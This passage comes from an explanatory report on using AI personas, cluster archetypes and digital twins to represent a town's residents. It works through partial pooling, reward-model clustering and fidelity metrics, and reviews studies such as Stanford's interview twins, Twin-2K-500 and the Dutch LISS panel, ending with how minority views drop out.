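Someone who has answered only a few questions needs a match to an archetype, and a question helps with this only if the archetypes would answer it differently. Bayes' rule shows how much it helps:

P(cluster k given the answers) ∝ (share of people in cluster k) × P(the answers given cluster k)

Suppose residents of the example town answer in line with their cluster nine times out of ten, and one resident says that ramps are essential. The cluster that cares most about ramps contains 8 per cent of the town, so the probability that she belongs to it is (0.08 × 0.9) / (0.08 × 0.9 + 0.92 × 0.1), or 44 per cent. If she gives the same kind of answer to a second, independent question about ramps, the probability rises to 88 per cent. A member of the largest cluster would reach 89 per cent after one question that separated that cluster equally well from the rest.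 Members of small clusters therefore need to answer more questions before the council can rely on the match.

Agreement rates are cruder, but much easier to explain to residents. *Building an Archetype* (Chumacero, 2026) used them to compare the 154 members of Chile's Constitutional Convention of 2021–2022 with eight ideological archetypes, such as Communist, Liberal and Conservative. These archetypes were based on definitions of ideologies, not clusters of people. Five language models read the proposals and predicted how each archetype would vote, without seeing any real votes. A member's affinity with an archetype is the share of votes on which the two agree, counting only votes where both have a clear yes or no.

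The choice of votes was crucial. If all the archetypes would support a proposal, a member who votes yes becomes more similar to all of them. Chumacero therefore kept only proposals with at least two of the eight archetypes on each side. The table shows how closely members' affinity with the Right archetype matched a standard left-to-right ranking based on the votes alone after this filtering. A score of 1 is a perfect match and −1 is a complete reversal.

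| Model that wrote the archetype's votes | All proposals it could classify | Only proposals that divide the archetypes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Claude | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Copilot | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Gemini | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Grok | −0.59 | 0.87 |

Before the filter, Grok's archetype would have matched members to the wrong side. Even the filtered figures are a less demanding test than they seem, because agreement with the voting record of the most left-wing member, with no archetype involved, reproduced the ranking with an absolute correlation of 0.97. In a more convincing test against real political groups, a random member of the right-wing party UDI had a higher affinity with the Conservative archetype than a random outsider in at least 99 per cent of cases. For the Communist archetype and Chile Digno, a coalition mainly of the Communist Party, the figure was 76 to 80 per cent.

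The method was less good at telling similar archetypes apart. With four of the five models, the Communist, Socialist and Social Democrat archetypes had identical correlations to three decimal places, which suggests that they voted almost identically. A council could calculate affinities with cluster-based archetypes in the same way, but it would have far fewer answers than the study, in which each model kept at least 1,195 proposals after the filter. A resident who agrees with an archetype on 70 per cent of questions overall could easily match it on anywhere from five to nine questions in a set of ten, so a short questionnaire cannot separate two archetypes with similar affinities.

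### Belonging to several clusters

Some people do not belong clearly to any one cluster. A resident at (5, 2) is three points from both (2, 2) and (8, 2), so either archetype would be a poor delegate for her. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, instead describe each person as a mix of K shared prototypes:

a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Here a is the person's position, the p's are the prototypes, and the weights w are never negative and add up to 1. Giving each archetype a weight of one half produces exactly (5, 2). The system learns the prototypes from everybody's choices, so for a new person it only has to learn the weights. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes the prototypes as "archetypal persona axes". They are similar to archetypes, but they are mathematical objects and cannot argue or bargain.

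Partial membership cannot represent every resident. The town's three archetypes form a triangle, and a resident at (9, 9), who strongly wants both buses and ramps, lies outside it. Each additional prototype also adds a weight to learn. When Chen and colleagues tested the method on artificial users with interests such as art or maths, new users had to answer more questions as the number of prototypes grew. In a separate simulation, several prototypes predicted worse than one when each user had given too few answers.

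Mixed views are also different from uncertainty about someone's cluster. Suppose the council thinks a resident is equally likely to be at (2, 2) or (8, 2). The midpoint has a squared error of 9 in either case, while picking one archetype at random has an average squared error of 18. The midpoint is the safer guess, but the delegate would then argue for a position the resident certainly does not hold. More questions would show which position the resident holds, whereas someone with mixed views will still have them after fifty questions.

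### Adjusting the base persona

Once a person has a match, their own answers can also correct the archetype. The council has two imperfect estimates of what the nurse wants. Her cluster's average ignores what is special about her, while the average of her own answers contains noise, because people answer differently depending on the wording or their mood. Partial pooling, a standard statistical method, combines the two:

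estimate = w × (her average) + (1 − w) × (cluster average)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

As before, τ² is the variance within the cluster. σ² is the noise in one answer, and n is the number of answers she has given on the matter. Her own answers count for more if she has given many, if they contain little noise, or if the members of her cluster differ a lot.

Suppose the cluster's average is 4, her own average is 7, τ² = 1 and σ² = 4. With four answers, σ²/n is 1, so w is 1/2 and the estimate is 5.5. With sixteen answers, σ²/n is 0.25, so w is 0.8 and the estimate is 6.4. The table also gives the expected squared error of each way of estimating a person's view, averaged over all members of the cluster.

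| Answers | Weight w | Estimate for her | Error using only the cluster average | Error using only own answers | Error after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 6.8 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The average of a person's own answers becomes as accurate as the cluster's average after n = σ²/τ² answers, which is four here. Tighter clusters raise this number. If τ² fell to 0.5, it would be eight.

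Pooling has the lowest error on average, but it helps typical members and hurts unusual ones. If the nurse's true score is 7 and she has given four answers, her expected squared error is 1 using her answers alone and 2.5 after pooling, which pulls her score towards those of people she disagrees with. For a resident whose true score is 4, pooling reduces the error from 1 to 0.25. If the nurse's average is three points, or three standard deviations, from the cluster's, she may also be in the wrong cluster, and the council should check that before it adjusts anything.

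The formula also assumes that the base persona expresses the cluster's average. If it answers 5 instead of 4, half of that error remains after four answers. A language model also does not apply the formula by itself. Builders can put the nurse's answers into the prompt next to the description of her cluster, but the model may give them too much weight or too little. Builders can at least test the result against the formula.

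### Reward models for clusters and individuals

Machine-learning researchers face the same trade-off with reward models, which score a text or an action by how much people would like it. A reward model usually learns from choices between pairs. The common Bradley–Terry formula turns a difference in scores r into a probability:

P(a person prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If everyone shares one reward model, opposite preferences cancel out. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. The shared model gives both styles nearly the same score and satisfies neither user.

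One remedy is to train a reward model for each cluster. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) is an early example. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues assign each user to the reward model that best explains the user's labels, retrain each model on its own users' labels, and repeat both steps. They also give labels from users outside the cluster a weight of 0.05, so that a small cluster does not depend entirely on a few noisy labels. With five clusters and 50 labels per user, this grouped simulated users much better than fitting a model to each user first and clustering afterwards (silhouette scores of 0.54 versus 0.12). A council with sparse data might also do better by forming its clusters and fitting its archetypes together.

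Such methods often treat the members of a cluster as identical. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) gives each cluster a single set of preferences and notes in a footnote that real members may differ slightly. This amounts to setting τ² to zero. The nurse's answers would then help choose her cluster but never adjust her delegate.

Mixtures of prototypes, which go back to 2024 work by Chen and colleagues, allow more variety. Zhang and colleagues combine prototypes with personal data by grouping users with k-means, then adding the average score based on a person's own history to the average score based on similar users in the same group. Together with sampling several scoring schemes for each person, this improved their results by about 3 per cent. But the two averages always count equally, however long the person's history is. In the example above,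 equal weights are right only for someone who has given exactly four answers.

The most personal option is an individual adapter, a small set of personal parameters on top of a shared model. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), all users share one representation of the possible answers, and each has their own weights for scoring them. VPL, a 2024 method that Kim and colleagues used for comparison, infers a short numerical profile of each user from their labelled examples and feeds it into a shared reward model. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to partial pooling. It splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, with a penalty that keeps the deviation small unless the data support it.

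### How many answers are enough?

Kim and colleagues compared cluster models with individual ones as the amount of data grew. Thirty simulated users labelled short recordings of a hopping robot as good or bad, and each weighted regular gait, stable posture and low energy use differently. With 10 to 50 labels per user, the cluster models produced much more satisfactory robot behaviour than the individual models. With 500 labels, the individual models gave the highest average satisfaction, so they overtook the cluster models somewhere between 50 and 500 labels on this task. That range does not carry over to a town, because the researchers chose both the users' tastes and the noise in their labels.

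Results from real people are less favourable to individual fitting. Eldagla and colleagues learned the shared part of their model from 140 people's choices between chatbot answers, then adjusted it to 60 new people. The shared part alone predicted 66.6 per cent of the new people's choices. Adjusting it with 5 of a person's own choices gave 65.4 per cent, and using 50 gave 66.1 per cent. In a separate check, the personal part did not improve predictions even for people with at least 200 recorded comparisons.

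The method can find personal differences when they are strong. For artificial users with opposing tastes, personal weights predicted 91 per cent of choices, compared with 52 per cent for a shared set. But it could have missed weaker differences. The study also compared individuals with the whole population, so it doesn't show that clusters would have done any better.

Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the published code for LoRe, a 2025 method for personal reward models. The code formatted preferred answers as ordinary text and rejected ones as lists with brackets, so a model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. After they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98 to about 59 per cent. Claims that a handful of answers is enough for a personal model therefore deserve some suspicion.

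Chen and colleagues found that using five prototypes instead of one barely improved accuracy in predicting people's real choices between summaries, from 59.3 to 59.7 per cent. A competing model that treated each person as a deviation from a general user reached 61.7 per cent, but it used a far larger language model. When the researchers gave two groups of users artificial colour preferences for images, accuracy was 75 per cent with one prototype and 95 per cent with several. They suspect that many datasets contain little real disagreement because annotators had to follow strict instructions.

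In such data, τ² may be small, and then even hundreds of answers reveal little about what sets a person apart. It is probably larger when a council closes a street, because some residents lose their route to work and others get a quiet road. The council can estimate both variances by asking some residents several questions about the same issue. The variation in each person's answers gives σ², and the variation between members of a cluster, after subtracting the noise, gives τ².

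### When an archetype can beat a digital twin

Let b be the distance between the persona and its cluster's average. By the error identity, the archetype has an expected squared error of τ² + b² for a random member. A simple digital twin that relies only on the person's own n answers has an error of σ²/n. The archetype is therefore more accurate when

n < σ² / (τ² + b²)

With σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, an archetype at the average outperforms a twin with up to three answers. An archetype one point off outperforms only a twin with a single answer, and one that is two points off does worse than even that twin. A language model that portrays the archetype poorly can therefore easily cancel the advantage of good clusters.

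In practice, twins also use a language model to fill gaps, so they have modelling errors of their own, and the formula only approximates the comparison. Also, n counts only the answers relevant to the question. A twin built from someone's two hundred comments about buses has little evidence of their views on ramps, so an archetype may still represent that person better on ramps.

An unadjusted archetype is usually less accurate than a twin if the person has a long and consistent record on the issue, or if the issue divides the cluster. It also does worse than a twin for people far from their cluster's average. If the nurse's true score is 7 and the archetype predicts 4, its squared error is 9, while a single answer of her own would have an expected squared error of 4. But the council cannot tell from one answer whether she is unusual or answered carelessly that day.

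## How closely do AI personas track what real people say and choose?

An archetype can make up for missing personal data only if the language model behind it portrays the cluster well. Researchers have mostly tested how well models portray individuals or demographic groups, and their results look contradictory. One well-known study reported 85 per cent accuracy for its digital twins, while in another the twins were hardly more accurate than personas based only on demographic details. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers measured.

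### Three kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely personas' answers match real people's answers. It can refer to individuals (a nurse's agent answers as she would), totals (the agents produce the right number of supporters), or the pattern of differences between people (residents who agree with each other have agents that agree).

In the example town, 8 of the 100 residents want step-free access and 92 do not. If all 100 personas answer "no", they match 92 residents, but the total is 0 supporters instead of 8. If 8 personas answer "yes" but belong to residents picked at random, the total is correct, but on average only about 85 residents have a persona that agrees with them. In neither case could the council tell who the eight supporters are. If every persona instead gives the opposite of its resident's answer, the personas match nobody and produce a total of 92 supporters, but they preserve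 the pattern of who differs from whom, because the eight supporters' personas still answer differently from the other 92.

For individuals, the simplest measure is the exact match rate, the share of questions on which persona and person choose the same option. On numerical scales, researchers often use

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between persona and person) / (range of the scale)

A persona that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. This measure is lenient, since a persona that always picks the midpoint scores 0.75 if people's answers spread evenly over the scale. Correlation across people is stricter. It is high only if residents who give higher answers also have personas that give higher answers, so personas that answer the same way for everyone get no credit.

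To assess aggregate results, researchers compare the averages or whole distributions of the personas' and people's answers. One measure, total variation distance, is the share of the personas' answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match.

For the pattern, one common measure is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It compares two groupings of the same residents, such as one formed from their real answers and one from their personas' answers. For every pair of residents, the analyst checks whether the groupings agree that the two belong together or apart. The Rand index, RI, is the share of pairs on which they agree, and the adjustment removes the agreement that chance would produce:

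ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (maximum RI − expected RI)

The ARI is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It can be high even when a small cluster is lost. If the personas merged the eight supporters of step-free access with the 44 bus supporters and grouped everyone else correctly, the ARI would still be 0.86.

### A test on Dutch households

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested all three kinds of fidelity on the same people. It used the LISS panel, which repeatedly surveys a random sample of Dutch households. Each persona was a digital twin of one respondent. It received information that person had given before 2023 and had to predict their later answers.

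The panel has recurring "core" questionnaires on subjects such as health, work, religion and politics, and one-off surveys on topical questions. In the first task, the twins were given a person's earlier one-off answers and predicted their core answers from 2023. In the second, they were given core answers and predicted responses to one-off surveys from 2023 and 2024. Neither task therefore included a person's answer to the same question from an earlier year. A council that repeats its questions could include last year's answers, which would make prediction easier.

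For each task, the researchers chose 500 respondents in proportion to gender, age group and type of household. Within each group they took the people with the most recorded answers, so these twins had more to work with than most residents would give a council. The researchers compared four designs:

- 34 background variables, such as age, income bracket and household composition
- the same variables plus a written profile of up to 1,500 words, which GPT-5.4 produced from the person's earlier answers
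- the profile plus earlier answers to questions with similar wording
- the profile plus earlier answers to questions with similar meaning

Three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) made predictions with each design. For comparison, GPT-5.4 also answered every question 500 times with no information about anyone. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on the core questions.

| What GPT-5.4 knew about the person | Exact match | Distance between distributions | Agreement between clusters (ARI) |
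|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.478 | 0.530 | 0.011 |
| Background variables | 0.507 | 0.375 | 0.000 |
| Background and profile | 0.521 | 0.338 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus answers with similar wording | 0.529 | 0.315 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus answers with similar meaning | 0.531 | 0.306 | 0.000 |

Gemini with similarly worded answers had the highest exact match rate of the twelve combinations, at 0.536. Personal data thus raised the number of correct answers per 100 questions from about 48 to 54. GPT-5.4 achieved more than half of its own improvement with the background variables alone. The F1 score, which gives less credit to a persona that keeps choosing the most popular option, rose from 0.306 to 0.444.

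Distributions improved much more. The distance in the table is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the people's distribution P and the personas' distribution Q:

JSD = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

M is the average of the two distributions, and KL(P‖M), the sum of P × log(P/M) over the answer options, measures how far P is from M. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical. With GPT-5.4, the distance fell by 42 per cent. Without information about the respondents, a model has little basis for varying its answers, so it probably repeats the most likely ones. When it is told that one respondent is a pensioner and another has small children, its answers spread out and resemble a population's, even where they are wrong for both people.

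It is hard to say how good 0.536 is because Jia and colleagues left out the obvious benchmark, a rule that gives everyone the most common human answer. They omitted it because nobody knows that answer before running the survey. The rule can do well on individual questions, as the 92 matches on step-free access show, so some of the twins may have done no better than the rule would have.

### Why the clusters matter most for archetypes

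To test the pattern of agreement, Jia and colleagues grouped the respondents with k-means twice, once by their real answers and once by their twins' answers. On the core questions, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the two groupings was 0.000 for nine of the twelve combinations. Claude Haiku with similarly worded answers had the highest ARI, 0.133, although Claude was the weakest of the three models at predicting individuals. This result looks fragile, because Claude's ARI was 0.000 with answers of similar meaning.

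This hardly matters for forecasting a referendum, as long as the totals are right. But an archetype represents people who supposedly agree with each other. If the council used twins to fill in residents' missing answers and then clustered the completed data, many residents would end up with a delegate for people they disagree with.

Clusters formed only from real answers partly avoid that problem, because the council still relies on models to extend each cluster's views to new issues. In the example town, a proposal for a tram might split the bus supporters or unite them with the supporters of step-free access. If models cannot reproduce who sides with whom even when they have a long record for each person, the council should not trust archetypes to predict such alliances without asking some residents.

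The zeros may make the personas look less accurate than they are. The respondents may not fall into clear groups at all, in which case the two groupings can disagree even if the personas are fairly accurate. It would help to know how well the respondents' own clusters match from one year to the next, but the study doesn't compare them.

The results also varied by task and subject. The twins' ARI ranged from 0.04 to 0.32 on the one-off surveys. When subjects were analyzed separately, some combinations reached about 0.6 to 0.7 on family and household, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.4 on work and schooling and 0.15 to 0.25 on housing. Family is an easy case because the background variables already describe the household. However, these figures are inconsistent with another part of the study's appendix, which describes cluster agreement as near zero in every core subject.

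### Interviews with 1,052 people

The best-known evidence in favour of digital twins comes from Stanford University, where researchers in 2024 had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and their views on controversial issues. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), each twin received the full transcript, along with comments a language model had written from the perspective of experts such as an economist or a social psychologist. People and twins then answered questions from the long-running US General Social Survey (GSS), took a personality test, played economic games and took part in five experiments.

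The twins matched people's GSS answers "85% as accurately" as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is a relative figure:

relative accuracy = (share of answers the twin matches) / (share the person repeats two weeks later)

The 85 per cent figure does not mean that the twins got 85 per cent of the answers right. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026), the newest version of the study, gives the absolute figures. The last column below divides each one by 79.5.

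| Source of the predictions | GSS answers matched (%) | Relative accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4 | 76 |
| Survey answers | 69.3 | 87 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 87 |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8 | 92 |
| Model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2 | 95 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 |

The interview improves accuracy, but by less than the 85 per cent might suggest, because a demographic persona already has a relative accuracy of 76 per cent. Out of 100 questions, the twin built from an interview gets 9 more right than the demographic persona and about 31 wrong. Survey answers worked as well as a two-hour conversation, so a council that cannot interview 4,000 people could send them a form instead.

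It is sensible to compare a simulation's accuracy with people's own consistency, but a simulation can exceed that consistency. Suppose the nurse has a settled view on a yes-or-no question and reports it correctly nine times out of ten. Two of her answers will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but an agent that always gave her settled view would match 90 per cent of her answers. A twin with a relative accuracy of 100 per cent could therefore still get some of her views wrong.

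The fine-tuned model's result is the most relevant to archetypes. Park and colleagues trained the model on what other participants had said about themselves and how they had answered the same questions. It then predicted a new person's answers better than the twins that had both survey and interview data but no such training. A council could similarly put a new proposal to some residents and use their answers to predict those of similar people. Clusters also rely on similar people giving similar answers, although this model predicted each person's answers separately and did not assign anyone to a shared agent.

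The revised study also examined eight distortions across the whole sample, including too little variation, attitudes that match ideology too closely, and exaggerated effects in experiments. Combining interviews and surveys closed a median of 53.5 per cent of the gap between demographic personas and real people, and the fine-tuned model closed 69.3 per cent. Neither reduced the personas' tendency to play economic games more rationally than people do. Personal data also did not improve predictions of choices involving real money, which are roughly the kind of choices delegates would make when bargaining over compensation for a closed street.

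### Twins built from 500 questions

In a larger test with data that others can check, *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues at Columbia University (2025) had 2,058 Americans answer about 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, finances and other topics. This took each person almost two and a half hours. When the researchers repeated 88 of the questions at least two weeks later, people's agreement with their own earlier answers was 81.7 per cent on the scale measure. The first AI twins built from these data scored about 72 per cent on questions they had not seen. That is 88 per cent of the score people achieved against their own earlier answers, very close to Stanford's figure.

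The group then ran a harder test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. Each twin's prompt contained all of its person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters. The researchers compared the twins with personas given only 14 demographic facts about the same person, with a model given no information about the person, and with random answers.

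| Source of the answers | Accuracy on the scale measure | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model without personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic persona | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Digital twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins did not beat the demographic personas on accuracy by a statistically significant margin, partly because the accuracy measure is so lenient that even random answers score 0.629. The twins did pick up something personal, but very little. Their correlation of 0.197 means that their answers account for roughly 4 per cent (0.197 squared) of the differences between people on a typical outcome.

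Peng and colleagues point out that the Stanford study reported much higher correlations but calculated them across questions for each person. Suppose everyone in a town rates parks at around 8 and parking fees at around 2. If an agent answers 8 and 2 for every resident, its answers will correlate almost perfectly with each resident's. The council still wouldn't know which residents mind the fees most, and a personal delegate needs that information.

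The twins also estimated group averages poorly. On average, the mean of their answers was 0.352 standard deviations away from the people's mean. For an evenly split yes-or-no question, that would be an error of nearly 18 percentage points. Peng and colleagues calculate that a random sample of about ten people would estimate the mean roughly as well, so a council that only needs an average would get a better estimate by telephoning thirty residents.

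The Stanford twins may look so much better because they were scored with different measures and asked different questions. The GSS is famous, so a model may have seen a lot of text about it in training. Peng and colleagues, who used new material in their own studies, add that the Stanford interviews are not public, so outsiders cannot check how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

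*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a Verasight report by Morris, Leff and Enns, found a similar pattern. A twin system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight is a survey firm with a commercial interest in human respondents, so its figures need independent confirmation. The difference is plausible, though, because a model can reproduce the usual result of a question that pollsters ask every week but has no past results to draw on for a question such as whether Mill Lane should close to through traffic.

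### Estimating totals from a small sample

Personas may be more useful for estimating a group's overall preferences when they add to a sample of real answers instead of replacing it. Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors, including Hidalgo, tested this with the Brazilian volunteers whose individual choices their models predicted better than the bundle rule did. The 67 policies form 2,211 possible pairs, far more than one person would compare, so much of each volunteer's preference data is missing. The researchers fine-tuned six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3, and used them to augment a random sample of the data. The augmented sample estimated the preferences of all the volunteers more accurately than the sample alone.

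This kind of gain has to shrink as the sample grows. If a town is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, the typical error is 5 percentage points for a random sample of 100 residents and about 1.6 for a sample of 1,000. A model whose estimate is always off by 3 points would be about as accurate as a sample of 280 people, so it can help a council a lot if the council has 100 answers, but only a little if it has 1,000.

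The result applies to the volunteers, who were not necessarily typical Brazilians, and the models were old by 2026. Each agent was also the twin of one person, not an archetype, though archetypes could fill gaps in a similar way. In the part of his 2026 thesis on Swiss parties, Gudiño-Rosero uses a test that may suit archetypes better. He checks whether the statements of a party's collective twin cover a wider range of its lawmakers' views than the party's official communications do.

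*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) also tries to reproduce totals, using a model trained on survey data without interviews or individual records. On unseen questions from familiar surveys, the model's total variation distance was 0.045, meaning that about 4.5 per cent of its simulated answers would have to change to match the real distributions. Using the national figure for every group gave 0.056. On entirely new questions, two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, came closer to the real distributions (0.037 and 0.033) than the specialised model (0.047). The personas represented population groups, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a persona would match any one member.

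### Are the right groups different?

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, propose a way to test whether models reproduce the differences between groups. They used four questions from the World Values Survey, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They divided respondents from five countries into as many as 687 demographic groups, defined by features such as country, sex, age and education. A model then answered as a member of each group.

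Their basic measure is the normalised earth mover's distance, which takes into account how far apart two answers are. For a question with K ordered options,

distance = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ over k from 1 to K − 1 of |P_k − Q_k|

where P_k and Q_k are the shares of people and of personas who chose option k or a lower one. The framework has three components:

- Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between each group's real answers and the model's answers for it.
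- Adaptability shows whether the groups differ by the right amount. Let A be the median distance between pairs of groups in the model's answers, divided by the same median in the survey. The score is A or 1/A, whichever is smaller.
- Structure shows whether the right groups differ. It is the rank correlation between the real distances and the simulated ones over all pairs of groups, with negative values set to zero.

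Suppose the example town's three clusters have average bus scores of 2, 8 and 5, in the order they first appeared, and their archetypes answer 5, 8 and 2. The distances between the clusters are 6, 3 and 3, and those between the archetypes are 3, 3 and 6. The median is 3 in both cases, so adaptability is perfect. But the greatest conflict among the clusters is between the first and second, while among the archetypes it is between the second and third, and structure is 0. In a negotiation, these archetypes would seek a compromise between the wrong parties.

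The overall score is the geometric mean of the three components, so one very low component lowers it sharply. With accuracy at 0.83, adaptability at 0.75 and structure at 0.06, the overall score would be 0.33, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was only 0.06. Structure was the weakest component in 159 of them. A rule that gave every group the same average answer had an accuracy between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, and was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of the 164 combinations.

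Most models made the groups too similar, but more variation did not solve the problem. Nine of the 52 combinations using models as released exaggerated the differences, and only one of those nine had a structure correlation above 0.1. Fine-tuning models on survey answers from Mexico brought their average answer closer to the Mexican average but did not improve the overall score within Mexico. Similarly, a council could tune its archetypes until the town-wide average is right without making them match people within the town any better.

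The survey data may explain some of this failure. With respondents divided into so many groups, part of the measured difference between groups is probably chance, which no model could reproduce. Demographic groups also tend to have similar views on these questions, which is why a single answer for everyone scores so well. Preference clusters are built to differ more, so a model should reproduce their differences more easily. These results don't establish that it would succeed, but the framework transfers well. A council would compare its clusters pair by pair on questions it had held back.

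The European study was more encouraging on group differences. Its model got the direction of these differences right in 84.3 per cent of cases, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. This is a much easier test than the one for structure, because it ignores the size of the differences and gives half credit for predicting no difference, so a model that treated all groups alike would score 50 per cent. The questions also came from survey families that the model had seen in training.

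### When do personas succeed?

Jia and colleagues trained a separate statistical model to predict whether a twin's answer would be correct. The best predictor was how much people disagreed about the question, followed by the number of answer options and how common the respondent's answers were. Twins did best on questions that most people answer alike and for respondents who usually give popular answers. When both conditions held, their F1 score was about 0.75 on the one-off surveys. Twins also did better on yes-or-no questions than on questions with many options.

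This pattern is worrying for a small cluster. The researchers measure disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are evenly split. In the example town, the yes-or-no question about buses scores 0.99 and the one about step-free access scores 0.40. The second looks easier because a persona that answers "no" matches most people, but it fails the eight who care most. Accuracy hardly differed by gender, age or type of household in the Dutch data, so a check by demographic group could easily miss such a failure. Pew Research Center similarly reports that AI estimates of public opinion tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

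How closely personas match real people also depends on the subject. In the Dutch study, the twins' distributions were closest to the real ones on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. They were furthest away on personality and on social integration and leisure, where answers depend more on personal experience. Political values change slowly, which should help archetypes. But a decision about traffic depends partly on values and partly on circumstances, such as working nights or having a child with asthma, that do not follow from someone's politics.

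More personal data usually help, but the gain varies widely. Survey answers or an interview added 9 percentage points in the Stanford study. In the Dutch study, adding a person's earlier answers to their background details improved the match rate by only 2 or 3 points on the core questions. Morris and colleagues found no benefit from more data or larger models. How relevant the data are to the questions probably explains some of the difference. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), which simulated US demographic groups, found that personas built from data on other subjects rarely did better than a prompt with a single demographic attribute. Errors in assigning demographic attributes to the personas were another major cause of poor results. Archetypes can also fail because their data cover other subjects or their demographic attributes are wrong.

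None of these studies compares preference-based archetypes with digital twins of the same people. The test by Peng and colleagues comes closest. Its demographic personas tied with the twins in accuracy but had lower correlation. They were not archetypes, however, because each description contained 14 facts, and few people would have shared exactly the same ones. Those facts also included party and political ideology, so the personas included information about people's preferences that a town's list of ages and addresses would not contain.

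Their figures nevertheless suggest that archetypes have a reasonable chance. If each archetype gives exactly its cluster's average answer, the correlation across people is

r = √(variance between clusters / total variance)

For archetypes to match the twins' average correlation of 0.197, the clusters would have to account for only about 4 per cent of the differences between people on a new question. That is a low bar, provided the archetypes accurately predict each cluster's average answer to questions its members have not yet answered. Researchers could test this with the public Columbia data. They would cluster the participants by their answers to the original 500 questions, build one archetype per cluster, and compare the archetypes' predictions with the twins' on the 164 new outcomes.

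## How do minority views disappear?

Even if archetypes matched digital twins on average, they could fail a small group completely. In the example town, two archetypes can serve 92 residents well but leave the eight supporters of step-free access with a delegate that opposes them. Their views can drop out at any of four stages, and later stages rarely restore them. The loss can happen when the council collects answers, when it forms clusters, when it combines a cluster's positions on several issues, or when a language model turns the result into an agent.

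### Who is missing from the data?

If the council surveys 20 of the 100 residents at random, it has a 16 per cent chance of reaching none of the eight who support step-free access. If it invites everyone, the result depends on who replies. Suppose half of the other 92 residents fill in the form but only two of the eight do, because the forms are at the top of the town hall stairs. Supporters then make up 4 per cent of the answers instead of 8.

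Pollsters usually correct for this by giving more weight to people from groups that seldom reply, but they have to know who belongs to those groups. If the council knows only residents' ages and addresses, and the eight vary in both as much as everyone else, weighting will not restore their share.

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, note that survey response rates have fallen sharply, and that the resulting bias is especially serious when it is related to something researchers cannot observe, such as political leanings. Even a large survey has few respondents in each group once researchers divide it by several characteristics. A common remedy, multilevel regression and poststratification, estimates the views of small groups partly from those of larger ones. Like the partial pooling that adjusted the nurse's archetype, it lowers the average error but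 can pull the estimates for unusual groups towards the rest.

Persona studies often don't report which groups their personas leave out. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies published between 2023 and 2025. Only 22 (35 per cent) discussed in their main text whether their personas were representative, and 27 targeted an undifferentiated "general population". Gender appeared in 25 studies and age in 19, but disability in only 5, sexual orientation in 3 and veteran status in 1. A third of the studies reused existing persona datasets without changes, so a gap in one popular dataset can reappear in many studies.

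The review covers every kind of persona, including fictional characters. Some studies tested whether a chatbot stays in character, and representativeness matters little for that. A study may also have used a good sample without discussing it. The 35 per cent figure therefore measures a gap in reporting and is only indirect evidence that minorities were missing. Even so, a council cannot assume that somebody has checked whom a published set of personas leaves out.

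An advantage of archetypes is that a council can build them from clusters of preferences without recording who has a disability, although it still has to ask people about ramps.

### When a small group shares an archetype

Now suppose that all 100 residents answer, but the council can afford only two archetypes. K-means then has to merge two of the town's three groups. Merging groups with n₁ and n₂ members increases the total squared error by

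(n₁ × n₂) / (n₁ + n₂) × d²

where d is the distance between the groups.

| Groups that share an archetype | Calculation | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|
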